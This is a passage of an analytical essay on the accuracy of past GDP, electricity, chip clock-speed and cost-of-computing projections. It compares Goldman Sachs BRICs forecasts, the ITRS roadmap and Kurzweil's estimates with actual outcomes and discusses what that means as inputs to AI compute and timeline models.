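The table compares Goldman's published five-year averages with actual growth. The actual figures come from the annual series in *Shaping A New World Order* up to 2017 and from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) after that. Each period includes its first and last years, as Goldman's periods do.

| Average growth, % a year (projected / actual) | 2000–05 | 2005–10 | 2010–15 | 2015–20 | 2020–25 |
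|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8.0 / 9.5 | 7.2 / 11.3 | 5.9 / 8.4 | 5.0 / 6.0 | 4.6 / 4.9 |
| Brazil | 2.7 / 3.1 | 4.2 / 4.3 | 4.1 / 2.2 | 3.8 / −1.0 | 3.7 / 2.2 |
| Russia | 5.9 / 6.8 | 4.8 / 4.2 | 3.8 / 2.2 | 3.4 / 0.4 | 3.4 / 2.0 |

India's statisticians have revised their annual figures heavily, so decade averages are safer to use for India. *The Path to 2075*, a later Goldman paper (Daly and Gedminas, 2022), puts India's growth at 6.9% a year in both the 2000s and the 2010s. The 2003 projection averages 5.7% for the 2000s and 5.9% for the 2010s. For 2020–25 it gives 5.7%, and the actual rate was 5.6%.

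These errors become large as they compound. By 2025 China's real output was about 52% larger than projected, while the projections for Brazil and Russia were about 41% and 32% too high. Wilson and Purushothaman had called their projections optimistic because they assumed reasonably good policy everywhere, but the projections for China and India were too low.

Early results were a poor guide to how well the BRICs projections would hold up. *How Solid are the BRICs?* (O'Neill, Wilson and colleagues, 2005) reported that all four countries had beaten their projected growth in 2004 by at least a percentage point, and concluded that they might reach their projected size sooner than expected. Brazil and Russia did about as well as projected until 2010 and then fell far behind. Daly and Gedminas found little pattern in which countries missed Goldman's forecasts after 2010. Income level hardly mattered.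 Countries whose export prices fell relative to their import prices did worse on average, but nobody forecasts commodity prices well enough for that to improve the projections.

### A total that came out nearly right

Wilson and Purushothaman's headline projection was that the BRIC economies could together be over half the size of the G6 economies by 2025, up from less than 15% in 2003. Their table puts the ratio at 53%. The actual ratio in 2025 was about 57% at market exchange rates.

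That looks very accurate for a 22-year projection of a quantity that had to quadruple, but the projection was far too low for over a decade. The actual ratio was 37% in 2010, against a projected 22%, and 50% in 2015, against a projected 31%. It then nearly stopped rising, reaching 56% in 2020 and 57% in 2025. The projected ratio caught up because it kept rising while the BRICs stalled. It reaches 68% in 2030, so it may soon be too high.

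Some errors also offset one another in the total. The next table gives each economy's size in 2025 as a percentage of the US economy and splits the gap between projected and actual size into two multipliers. The growth multiplier compares actual with projected real growth, relative to the United States. The currency multiplier accounts for the rest of the gap. Multiplying the projected size by both gives the actual size.

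| Country | Projected size, % of US | Actual size, % of US | Growth multiplier | Currency multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 55.7 | 63.8 | 1.62 | 0.71 |
| India | 17.3 | 12.7 | about 1.3 | about 0.57 |
| Russia | 12.3 | 8.3 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Brazil | 9.2 | 7.5 | 0.75 | 1.08 |

China's growth alone would have brought its economy to about 90% of the US level. The currency rose much less than the model required, which brought the figure back to 64%. India grew faster than projected and still ended up smaller in dollars, because the rupee gained almost nothing against the dollar after inflation. Russia missed on both counts. (The currency multiplier also picks up later revisions to the size of each economy in 2003. Statisticians in China and Brazil raised theirs, so the currencies did somewhat worse than the table suggests.)

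Wilson and Purushothaman also made an offsetting error in their projections for the rich countries. They projected that Japan's economy would be 30% the size of the US economy in 2025, but it was 14%. That shortfall made the G6 smaller than projected, which raised the BRICs' share.

Daly and Gedminas defend the currency model, which they say worked fairly well over the previous ten years, with the prominent exception of the dollar. This exception is damaging because every figure in the comparison is in dollars. AI developers also buy most of their chips in dollars.

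Currency movements can also be misleading over a shorter period, as they were for Brazil. Wilson, Burgi and Carlson (2011), in *The BRICs Remain in the Fast Lane*, noted that Brazil had overtaken Italy in 2010, about ten years earlier than Goldman had projected in 2008. Much of this rise came from a real appreciation of nearly 50% in Brazil's currency over two years. They acknowledged that exchange rates can temporarily change the rankings, but thought the BRICs' recent advances "should have staying power". By 2015 Italy was slightly ahead again, and it was still ahead in 2025.

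### The year China passes the United States

The date when China becomes the largest economy at market exchange rates gets more attention than any other output of these models. Goldman's forecast of that date has moved 15 years in one direction and about nine in the other.

| Goldman Sachs projection | Year in which China passes the US |
|---|---|
| October 2003 | 2041 |
| December 2005 | 2040 |
| Last set before March 2007 | 2035 |
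| March 2007 | 2027 |
| December 2009 | 2027 |
| December 2011 | 2026 |
| December 2022 | about 2035 |

In *The N-11*, Wilson and Stupnytska (2007) brought the date forward the most, from 2035 to 2027. They attributed the BRICs' faster rise mainly to strong recent growth, an 11% upward revision to Brazil's GDP, and somewhat more optimistic assumptions about productivity. They had also begun to set each country's catch-up speed using a score for its growth conditions, such as inflation, schooling and the rule of law. Goldman's specialists on China and India thought even the new projections were too cautious.

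The financial crisis didn't change the projected date. In *The Long-Term Outlook for the BRICs and N-11 Post Crisis*, O'Neill and Stupnytska (2009) judged that the long-term projections looked more likely to come true because the BRICs were recovering better than the rich countries. The 2026 date quoted in The Moscow Times (2012) comes from a Goldman paper of late 2011, when confidence in emerging markets was near its peak. Daly and Gedminas later changed the date to about 2035, mainly because they had cut their estimate of China's potential growth. They also dropped the growth-conditions scores, which had poorly predicted which countries would catch up.

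The dates mostly followed recent performance, as the US projections of 1997 to 2001 did. But errors in forecasting growth account for the smaller part of the error in the 2026 date for China's economy to equal that of the United States. Goldman's 2011 forecasts for growth in the 2010s were within 0.2 percentage points a year of the outcome for both countries. In 2020–25 China outgrew the United States by 2.5 percentage points a year, compared with the 3.3 implied by the 2011 forecasts. Together these errors make China's economy about 4% smaller relative to the US economy than forecast. Yet in 2025 China's economy was only 64% the size of the American one. Nearly all of the shortfall came from exchange rates and from Chinese prices rising more slowly than expected.

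The current projected date for China's economy to match that of the United States, 2035, depends even more on the exchange rate. Daly and Gedminas project that China will grow 4.0% a year in 2024–29 and 2.5% in the 2030s, and the United States 1.9% and 1.7%. Starting from the actual sizes in 2025, those rates alone would take China's economy to about 73% of the US level by 2035. To match the US economy that year, China's currency would also have to rise by about 38% after inflation. Without any appreciation, the projected growth rates imply that China's economy would peak at about three-quarters the size of the US economy in the 2040s and then decline relative to it, because Daly and Gedminas project faster growth in the United States from the 2050s.

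The projected date when one economy overtakes another is close to useless as an input to an AI timeline model. If the two are similar in size and growing at similar rates, small changes to either growth path can move the date to any decade or mean it never comes. The ratio of their sizes in a given year is much less sensitive to such changes, and it is the input a compute model requires.

### Regression to the mean

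In Goldman's model, poor countries grow fast because they are poor. But in their 2014 paper *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found that a country's growth in one decade only weakly predicts its growth in the next, and that unusually fast growth tends to fall back towards the world average. Periods of growth above 6% a year per person typically lasted about nine years, and growth then usually fell to around 2%. In developing countries, the slowdown was often sudden.

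By then, China had been an exception for more than thirty years. Pritchett and Summers thought this made a slowdown more likely, given China's high levels of state control and corruption, but they didn't call a sharp one inevitable. Their main advice was to plan for a much wider range of outcomes.

The IMF economists' benchmark, which predicts a country's growth per person from its growth in the previous decade, offers a simple test of the idea. The table applies the benchmark to the four BRICs for the 2010s, adding back approximate population growth, and compares the results with the two Goldman projections and with the assumption that nothing changes.

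| Growth in 2010–19, % a year | No change from 2000–09 | Goldman, 2003 | Goldman, 2011 | Regression benchmark | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10.3 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| India | 6.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Russia | 5.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Brazil | 3.4 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Average miss, points | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | |

All four methods miss by about two percentage points a year on average. Goldman's 2011 forecasts, made when the decade had already begun, were no better than its 2003 projections. They were almost perfect for China and India but very inaccurate for Brazil and Russia. Regression to the mean came closest for Brazil and Russia and did badly for China and India. Four countries are too few to rank the methods, and choosing one because it worked for China means relying on a single observation.

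Regression to the mean correctly predicted that China's growth would slow, but the slowdown has been less rapid than it predicted. The benchmark was almost three percentage points too low for the 2010s. For the 2020s it gives about 3.5%, while China's official figures show average growth of 4.9% in 2020–25, though many economists think those figures are overstated. Apart from the pandemic, the slowdown has been gradual. The IMF expects growth of 4.4% in 2026 and 3.3% in 2031, so growth would fall to 3.5% only around the end of the decade.

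If a growth projection is off by an average of two percentage points a year, the projected economy will be about 22% too large or too small after ten years, roughly twice CBO's typical ten-year error for the United States. Projections for developing countries have also been both too high and too low. Subtracting a standard allowance for optimism would have improved the 2003 projections for Brazil and Russia but worsened those for China and India.

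### Electricity

AI developers need power and buildings as well as money, so physical capacity might be a better guide than GDP. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the Department of Energy, has projected electricity use for decades. Like CBO, it assumes in its main case that current laws stay in place. It also publishes reviews that compare the main case of every past US outlook with what happened.

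In the mid-2000s the agency expected US electricity use to grow by somewhat under 2% a year to 2025. Demand hardly rose between 2007 and the early 2020s, and over the full twenty years it grew by roughly half a per cent a year. The projections for 2025 were therefore a quarter or more too high. Electricity sales were also lower than projected in most editions from that period. Part of the error came from GDP, which grew more slowly than forecasters expected. More efficient lighting and appliances and the decline of heavy industry explain much of the rest.

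The error for China was larger and in the opposite direction. The agency's international projections from the same years showed Chinese electricity use growing roughly 4% or 5% a year. Actual use grew more than 7% a year and quadrupled in two decades, so the projection for 2025 was only about 60% of the actual level.

These errors compound when the two countries are compared. The mid-2000s projections imply that China and the United States would now use roughly similar amounts of electricity, but China uses about two and a half times as much. Goldman's 2003 figures for dollar GDP were off by about 15% on the same comparison. Electricity use isn't converted at an exchange rate, so no currency error offset the growth error.

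### Does GDP or electricity predict AI compute?

Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers found that about 75% of the computing performance it identified was in the United States and about 15% was in China, a ratio of five to one. The survey covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, and Chinese operators disclose less than American ones, so the true gap may be smaller.

At market exchange rates, the US economy is about 1.6 times the size of China's, so GDP ranks the two countries correctly but understates the gap in national capacity by a factor of about three. At purchasing-power parity, China's economy is larger, which reverses the ranking. Electricity is the least accurate measure, because China leads by two and a half to one, which is off by a factor of about twelve.

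GDP looks like an even worse guide to AI capacity when other countries are considered. Germany and Japan have the third and fourth largest economies but only marginal shares of the compute in Epoch AI's survey. The United Arab Emirates, whose economy is about a tenth the size of Germany's, is building one of the largest AI data-centre campuses in the world, using American chips with the US government's permission.

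GDP and electricity are better understood as limits. A country's AI compute depends on whichever of its inputs is scarcest:

national AI compute ≈ the smallest amount that its money, chips, electricity or data centres would allow

An abundance of one input doesn't make up for a shortage of another. In the United States, developers have plenty of money and access to the best chips but increasingly struggle to get enough power. In China, power is comparatively plentiful and advanced chips are scarce. Even a correct projection of China's electricity supply therefore describes an input that isn't currently limiting its AI development.

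### A cause outside the growth models

Advanced chips are scarce in China largely because of foreign export restrictions. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has changed the rules several times since. The Netherlands had already been withholding export licences for the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Chinese firms have stockpiled and smuggled chips, rented computing abroad and built their own chips, but the lack of advanced machines limits how many good chips they can make.

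No growth model from 2003 accounted for export controls. Wilson and Purushothaman listed openness to trade among the conditions for growth, but they meant a country's own willingness to trade, and their model had no term for other countries refusing to sell it particular goods. Daly and Gedminas, writing two months after the 2022 export controls, named protectionism as one of the two main risks to their projections, but they treated it as a threat to growth in general.

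The controls have had little visible effect on China's GDP. The economy grew 5.4% in 2023 and 5.0% in each of the next two years, close to what a forecaster in 2011 would have expected. A projection can therefore be right about a country's output and badly wrong about its AI capacity. It is hard to say how much of the five-to-one gap the controls explain, because American technology companies were already outspending Chinese ones before 2022. A change of policy could also close part of the gap quickly. Because trade rules change abruptly, a modeller would do better to use separate paths for tighter and looser controls than a smooth growth rate.

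### Where AI forecasts rest on national assumptions

Cotra's model has the most visible national assumption, a spending ceiling tied to frontier GDP. A modeller who relied on Goldman's projections would have switched from US to Chinese GDP at some point. In the 2003 projections, China's economy is 26% larger than the US economy in 2050, which raises the ceiling by 0.1 orders of magnitude. In the 2007 projections, it is 84% larger, which raises the ceiling by 0.26 orders of magnitude. Measuring GDP at purchasing-power parity today would raise it by a little over 0.1. Goldman's 15-year swing in the crossing date therefore changes Cotra's ceiling by much less than a factor of two.

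A more important, unstated assumption in the model is that the leading country's companies can buy the chips. If China became the largest economy while export controls remained in place, 1% of its GDP would buy much less computing than the price trend implies.

*AI 2027* uses national capacity differently. Its scenario gives China about 12% of the world's AI compute in 2026, from domestic chips, older imports and smuggling. That share determines how closely the leading Chinese developer follows the American one, and that gap affects how much risk the characters accept. If the share were wrong by half, the story would change a good deal, but the date when the leader first reaches a given capability would change much less.

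The models that use a preset path for the leading developer's compute implicitly assume that the leader is in a country that can buy advanced chips, that its utilities and local governments will let it build, and that Taiwan, where a single company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, will keep producing and exporting them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* derives its growth rate from that supply chain, so an interruption in Taiwan would directly affect that rate. None of the economic projections examined here would have helped account for that risk, because they estimate how much countries will produce and assume that trade will continue.

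## Projections of the cost of computing

The amount of computing a dollar buys (FLOP per dollar in the core equation) has grown by 30% a year or more, far faster than any national economy. In the 2000s, forecasters usually based their projections of it on "Moore's law", a name for at least four different trends, one of which stopped around 2005.

### Four trends under one name

Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. His observation was about transistors, the tiny switches that chips are made of, and the other three trends only loosely follow from it.

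| Quantity | What it measures | After 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | How many switches fit on one chip | Kept doubling every two to three years |
| Clock speed | Cycles per second, in gigahertz (GHz) | Almost stopped rising |
| Operations per second | Calculations that one chip completes each second | Kept rising, mostly through parallel work |
| Operations per dollar | Operations per second divided by the chip's price | Doubled about every 2.5 years on graphics processors |

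AI timeline models use the last of these, which is a product of three factors:

operations per dollar = transistors per dollar × operations per transistor per cycle × clock speed

Rising clock speeds accounted for much of the growth during most of the 1990s. Intel's fastest processors went from 100 MHz in 1991 to 2 GHz in 2001 (Young 2005, *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors*), a rise of about 35% a year. Their clock speed reached 3.8 GHz in 2005 and then stopped rising.

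### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A chip turns nearly all of its electricity into heat. The power it draws for switching is roughly

power ≈ number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance reflects how much charge each switch has to move. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30%. Its capacitance also falls by 30%, and twice as many transistors fit in the same area. If they can cut the voltage by 30% too, each transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast on half the power, and the chip gets no hotter. The IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described this in 1974.

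Chipmakers didn't follow that recipe. Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues (2002) note in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* that voltage had been falling only 15% per generation while clock speeds doubled. At those rates, the formula implies that each new transistor uses as much power as the larger one it replaces. A chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, so it gives off twice the heat. That could continue for only a few generations before cooling became impractical.

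Designers also could not lower the voltage further, because transistors built for very low voltages never switch off completely and therefore leak current. In a talk on processor design, Naffziger (2006) pointed out that when a faster clock needs a higher voltage, power rises with the square of that voltage. If the required voltage rises in proportion to clock speed, power rises with the cube of clock speed.

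The cube rule also made parallel chips attractive. Two processors running at 80% of full speed draw about as much power as one at full speed (2 × 0.8³ = 1.02) and do 1.6 times the work, if the job can be split between them. Transistors were still getting smaller, so both processors could fit on one chip. Intel and AMD were already switching to parallel chips when *Live Law, Dying Corollaries* (2005) appeared on a chip-design blog.

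Graphics processors (GPUs) took parallel computing much further, with thousands of simple arithmetic units working at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to divide among these units. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and used to train many recent AI models, runs at just under 2 GHz, about half the clock speed of a 2005 desktop processor. But it performs tens of thousands of times as many operations per second, counting the short 16-bit operations that AI developers use.

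### The chip industry's roadmap

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) is the best record of what the industry projected. Chipmakers, suppliers and researchers from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States wrote a new edition every two years, each covering the next 15 years. The 2001 edition had 839 contributors. The next table compares its projected clock speeds with those in the 2005 and 2007 editions.

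| Clock speed, GHz | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition | Fastest processors on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.2 | 5.2 | | 3.8 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 | about 5 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 | about 5 |
| 2020 | | 73.1 | 12.4 | about 5 |

The last column is generous to the roadmap. IBM's server and mainframe chips set most of those records, and ordinary desktop processors mostly ran at 3 to 4 GHz until the late 2010s. (The projections are for the fastest circuits on a chip, which can run somewhat ahead of the advertised speed, but that doesn't explain a gap of this size.)

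The roadmap's 2001 edition put clock speeds slightly too low for 2001, at 1.7 GHz when Intel reached 2.0 GHz that year. The 2005 edition was wrong even about 2005, and its contributors had raised the projection for 2016 by 38% just as clock speeds were stalling. In July 2005, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005), the US industry's representative on the roadmap committee called the new edition "significantly more aggressive" on several measures. It projected that clock speeds would grow 19% a year to 2020. They grew about 2% a year, an error of 17 percentage points, and the projected speed for 2020 was about 14 times the actual speed. By comparison, CBO's worst ten-year error for US output growth was 1.2 percentage points a year.

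In 2007, ITRS cut its projection for 2016 by more than three-quarters. A footnote explains that transistors could still get about 17% faster each year, but the design group now assumed that clocks would speed up by only about 8% a year, partly because they had already slowed and partly to keep a chip's power under 200 watts. The new projection for 2016 was still nearly twice the actual speed.

The same editions did far better on how small things would get.

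| Measure, from the 2005 edition | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Half the spacing between neighbouring wires, 2009 | 52 nm | 54 nm |
| Length of a transistor's gate, 2009 | 20 nm | 29 nm |
| Transistors on a high-performance processor, 2010 | 2.2 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Transistors per cm², 2010 | 710 million | about 570 million |
| Transistors per cm², 2016 | 2.9 billion | about 2.5 billion |
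| Transistors per cm², 2020 | 7.2 billion | about 6.6 billion |

The 2009 sizes and the two-billion-transistor processor, an Intel server chip, come from *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends* (Allan, 2010). The densities are for Nvidia's largest GPU in each year, calculated from its published transistor count and area. Other chips would give different densities, but these are the ones that matter for AI. The 2005 edition projected that density would rise 32-fold in fifteen years, and its figure for 2020 was only about 10% too high. The least accurate projection was for gate length, the measure most closely tied to switching speed.

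A price projection also held up well. According to Allan and colleagues, the 2001 edition projected that the cost of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, would fall to 0.042 millionths of a cent per bit by 2016, or about $3.60 per gigabyte. Buyers in 2016 paid roughly $3 to $5 per gigabyte.

### Targets or forecasts?

Defenders of the roadmap reply, with good reason, that its figures were targets. Allan and colleagues describe the roadmap as written "in the spirit of a challenge", setting out what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law. Kahng (2002), who chaired the design group, lists "'Requirement' vs. 'Prediction'" among the project's tensions in the slides *ITRS-2001 Overview*. The contributors also marked requirements that had no known solution and nicknamed them "red bricks".

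The 2001 edition, which projects clock speeds of 28.8 GHz in 2016, also includes a warning that processors designed in the usual way would by then exceed their power limits more than 25-fold. Kahng explained that only half of the past doubling in clock speed per generation had come from faster transistors. The other half came from doing less work in each cycle, and designers had almost no room left to reduce it further. The 2001 edition therefore projected slower growth than a doubling per generation, but its projection was still far too high.

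But contributors and readers also treated the figures as forecasts. According to its foreword, ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) "predicts the main trends in the semiconductor industry" over 15 years. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, an engineering text written when the fastest chips ran slightly above 3 GHz, forecasts 10 GHz within five years. Anyone who copied the roadmap's clock speeds into a forecast was therefore using them as contributors and other readers did, and the full error counts against that use.

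If the roadmap's figures were targets rather than forecasts, its successes are also weaker evidence of forecasting accuracy. Suppliers used the roadmap to decide which machines and materials to have ready and when, so the industry was spending heavily to meet its density targets. An outside forecaster without that influence would probably do worse.

### Projections written for AI

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) used dozens of charts to argue that computing was improving exponentially and would soon match the brain. The source note for its chart of microprocessor clock speed, on the page *Microprocessor Clock Speed*, lists "Data from 2001–2016" and credits the 2002 update of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Most of those years were still in the future when the book came out, so the chart presented industry targets as part of the historical trend.

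Kurzweil's main hardware projection, which didn't depend on that chart, was that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020. Kurzweil estimated that a working model of the human brain would need that much. In late 2020 Nvidia launched a consumer graphics card with a list price of $699 that could perform 3×10¹³ 32-bit operations per second. At that price, $1,000 bought about 4×10¹³ operations per second, less than 1/200 of the projected amount. Shops often charged much more than the list price.

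A more favourable choice of hardware and number format narrows the gap but doesn't close it. By Epoch AI's figures for data-centre chips, $1,000 bought about 9×10¹³ 16-bit operations per second at the end of 2025. If every operation were only four bits wide, the figure would be 3.5×10¹⁴, still about 30 times below the 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil projected for 2020. A $1,000 computer performed roughly 10¹⁰ operations per second in 2005, so his projection required a doubling every nine months. Kurzweil thought the rate of growth was itself increasing, but the growth rate of price-performance was not.

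Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* in 2008. They listed how much computing a simulation of the brain would need at different levels of detail, and the earliest year in which a $1 million machine might supply it:

| Level of detail | FLOP per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
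| Individual neurons firing | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | 2033 |
| Chemistry within neurons | 10²⁵ | 2044 |

The first date was roughly right for one kind of hardware. In 2008, consumer graphics cards costing $1 million in total, excluding the computers to house them, could perform 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second. The first supercomputer to reach that speed on 64-bit operations, which scientific work usually requires, began operating the same year and cost about $100 million.

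The second date has passed. In 2019 Nvidia's main data-centre GPU cost about $10,000 and performed 1.25×10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, so $1 million bought about 1.3×10¹⁶, one-eightieth of the amount projected. By the end of 2025 it still bought less than a tenth of that amount.

The dates require computing per dollar to double about every 1.1 years. That is close to the pace at which the world's fastest supercomputers were then improving, partly because governments kept paying for bigger ones. Sandberg and Bostrom had also estimated the trend in cost alone. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* reports that they found computing per dollar doubling every 1.7 years in instructions per second and every 2.3 years in FLOP per second. Starting from 10¹⁵ in 2008, the 2.3-year trend reaches 10¹⁸ in about 2031. Extending Epoch AI's current trend from the end of 2025 gives about 2032. The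 2.3-year trend therefore predicted hardware progress well, but the published dates were more than a decade too early.

### What a dollar of computing has bought

Any figure for computing per dollar depends on the processor, the number format and the kind of price. A 16-bit number takes up half the space of a 32-bit number, and a chip can usually process at least twice as many 16-bit numbers per second. An H100, which has special circuits for AI arithmetic, can process about 15 times as many. The table gives the main trends.

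| Period and processors | Operations counted | Price | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2021, 470 GPUs | 32-bit | Purchase | 2.5 |
| The 26 of these used in AI research | 32-bit | Purchase | 2.1 |
| The best value each month | 32-bit | Purchase | 3.0 |
| The 91 with 16-bit figures | 16-bit | Purchase | 2.3 |
| 2023–2025, 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | All formats, adjusted for width | Purchase | 1.7 |

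These estimates all come from Epoch AI. Older estimates varied more. One from 2019 gave a doubling time of 4.4 years for 32-bit operations and 1.8 years for specialised 16-bit operations, though the second figure was based on only nine data points. Cotra's assumption of 2.5 years fits the 2006–2021 record almost exactly. The superforecasters' 2022 answers implied a doubling time of 4.1 years, which was too long.

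The latest series, from Epoch AI, measures something slightly different from the others. It divides the total performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Each chip's operations are multiplied by their width in bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. On this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still gives 49% as the current rate.

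Three years is a short record, and the growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Using only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. But a longer comparison also gives a doubling every 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and offers 37 times the performance per dollar.

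Prices include profit as well as the cost of making the chip. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay manufacturers little more than cost, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's large margin. Partly for that reason, Google's TPU v6e offers more than three times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB200. Average performance per dollar could therefore improve because buyers switched suppliers, even if the technology stayed the same. Purchase prices also leave out electricity, cooling and buildings, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes of a related series.

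Cotra's model uses rental prices, which include those costs. In 2020 she estimated that a dollar would buy 4×10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. In October 2025 an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour. Running at a third of its peak 16-bit speed, as Cotra assumed, it would deliver about 7×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Her estimate was therefore too low by a factor of 1.75, a small error for an input she thought especially likely to be wrong.

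### The memory shortage of 2026

Five months later the same rental cost $2.35, whereas the 49% trend would have lowered it to about $1.44. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which tracks these contracts by surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers, reports that most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as better chips arrived. At the March price, the H100 delivers 5×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which brings it most of the way back to Cotra's figure.

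Demand for AI services was one cause and memory was another. AI chips need a lot of very fast DRAM, stacked beside the processor to supply it with data. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price therefore rose about 4.5-fold. That increase cancels more than four years of falling prices at the rate in the 2001 roadmap, which had prices halving every two years.

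The effect on AI chips has been much smaller so far. Buyers paid nearly $200 billion for the chips in 2025. Components cost about $52 billion, and memory alone made up roughly a sixth of the chips' price. Doubling the cost of memory would add about 16% to the price of a chip if the designer passed on only the extra cost. Nvidia has reportedly told large customers to expect a similar increase, of 15% or a little more, on servers in early 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026), a post on a computing vendor's blog. An increase of that size would cancel about five months of progress at the current trend.

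Memory also matters for projections of spending. TrendForce, a firm that follows the chip trade, forecasts in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure will grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory and flash storage taking 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If their 2025 spending is set at 100, spending on everything else would be about 105 in 2026 and 95 in 2027. In 2027, then, companies would spend half as much again as in 2026 but have less left for processors, buildings and power. These shares are surprisingly high, even though they cover ordinary servers and storage as well as AI chips, and the 2027 share is a forecast made during a price spike. But they illustrate how far growth in spending can diverge from growth in computing.

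Falling cost curves apply when manufacturers can expand production to meet demand. A memory factory takes years to build, so in the meantime extra demand mostly raises the price. In 2026, buyers were bidding for a nearly fixed supply, and there is no sign that memory had become several times harder to make. SemiAnalysis found that server makers raised prices by more than their own costs had risen, and that some operators then delayed or cancelled new data centres, which left fewer GPUs to rent and made the shortage worse for a while.

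Past memory shortages have ended in gluts and steep price falls once new factories opened, which suggests treating the current shortage as a temporary jump in prices and leaving the long-run trend unchanged, though nobody knows how long the shortage will last. In its November forecast, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), TrendForce expects prices to keep rising through most of 2027, for a total increase of 8% to 31% over the year. Industry sources quoted by Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, expect shortages to worsen in 2027 as the leading manufacturers restrict shipments. Epoch AI's price-performance series ends in 2025, before most of the current shortage, so the 49% trend may weaken once it includes 2026.

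### When the trend is right and the explanation is wrong

Computing kept getting cheaper after clock speeds stopped rising, so someone in 2005 who expected faster clocks to keep lowering its cost would have predicted this correctly for the wrong reason. Sandberg and Bostrom found that FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.3 years, using data on ordinary processors mostly from the years when clock speeds were rising. For GPUs from 2006 to 2021, it doubled every 2.46 years, with little contribution from clock speed. Extending the older trend for fifteen years would have overestimated FLOP per dollar by only about a third. Extending their trend in instructions per second would have overestimated it by a factor of more than six, so the choice of measure mattered more than the end of rising clock speeds.

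The trend continued because buyers wanted cheaper calculation and didn't care how they got it. When one source of improvement stalled, engineers and investment moved to the others. More of each chip was devoted to arithmetic, and calculations used numbers with fewer bits. Kurzweil made a version of this argument, pointing out that exponential growth had continued through the moves from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors. He expected the next move to be from flat silicon chips to three-dimensional molecular computing. That hasn't happened, but growth has continued, at a lower rate than the charts in his book projected.

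The trend line for the cost of computing held up for AI partly by luck. The video game market had funded the development of highly parallel chips before AI researchers had much use for them, and neural networks happened to suit those chips. Programs that have to run one step after another have gained far less since 2005, so the same trend line would have been badly wrong about the cost of running them.

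For a timeline model, extrapolating FLOP per dollar directly is therefore safer than deriving it from projected clock speeds or transistor sizes. The roadmap's contributors understood the components better than anybody, and their clock speed projection was still off by a factor of 14. Knowing how a trend works is more useful for spotting where it might end. For example, going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit, so gains from shorter formats can't continue for another twenty years, even if the fitted line extends that far.

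Even when a trend fits past data well, a modeller must also choose which period to fit. Over 25 years, a doubling time of 1.7 years gives 26 times as much computing per dollar as one of 2.5 years, and both match data on chips that developers used for AI. The longer record covers more changes of technology, while the shorter one covers the chips that developers now buy. A modeller has no strong reason to discard either, so the range should include both before any allowance for statistical error, which grows with the length of the forecast.

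## Projections of spending on AI hardware

Four terms link the economy to what a developer spends on one training run:

cost of one run = GDP × share of GDP invested in AI × developer's share of that investment × share of the developer's budget spent on the run

Economists' growth projections cover only GDP, the steadiest of the four. Between 2022 and 2026, US GDP grew by about a quarter in current dollars. Over the same years, capital expenditure at the five technology firms that build most AI data centres grew almost fivefold, from $155 billion to a forecast $755 billion (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*).

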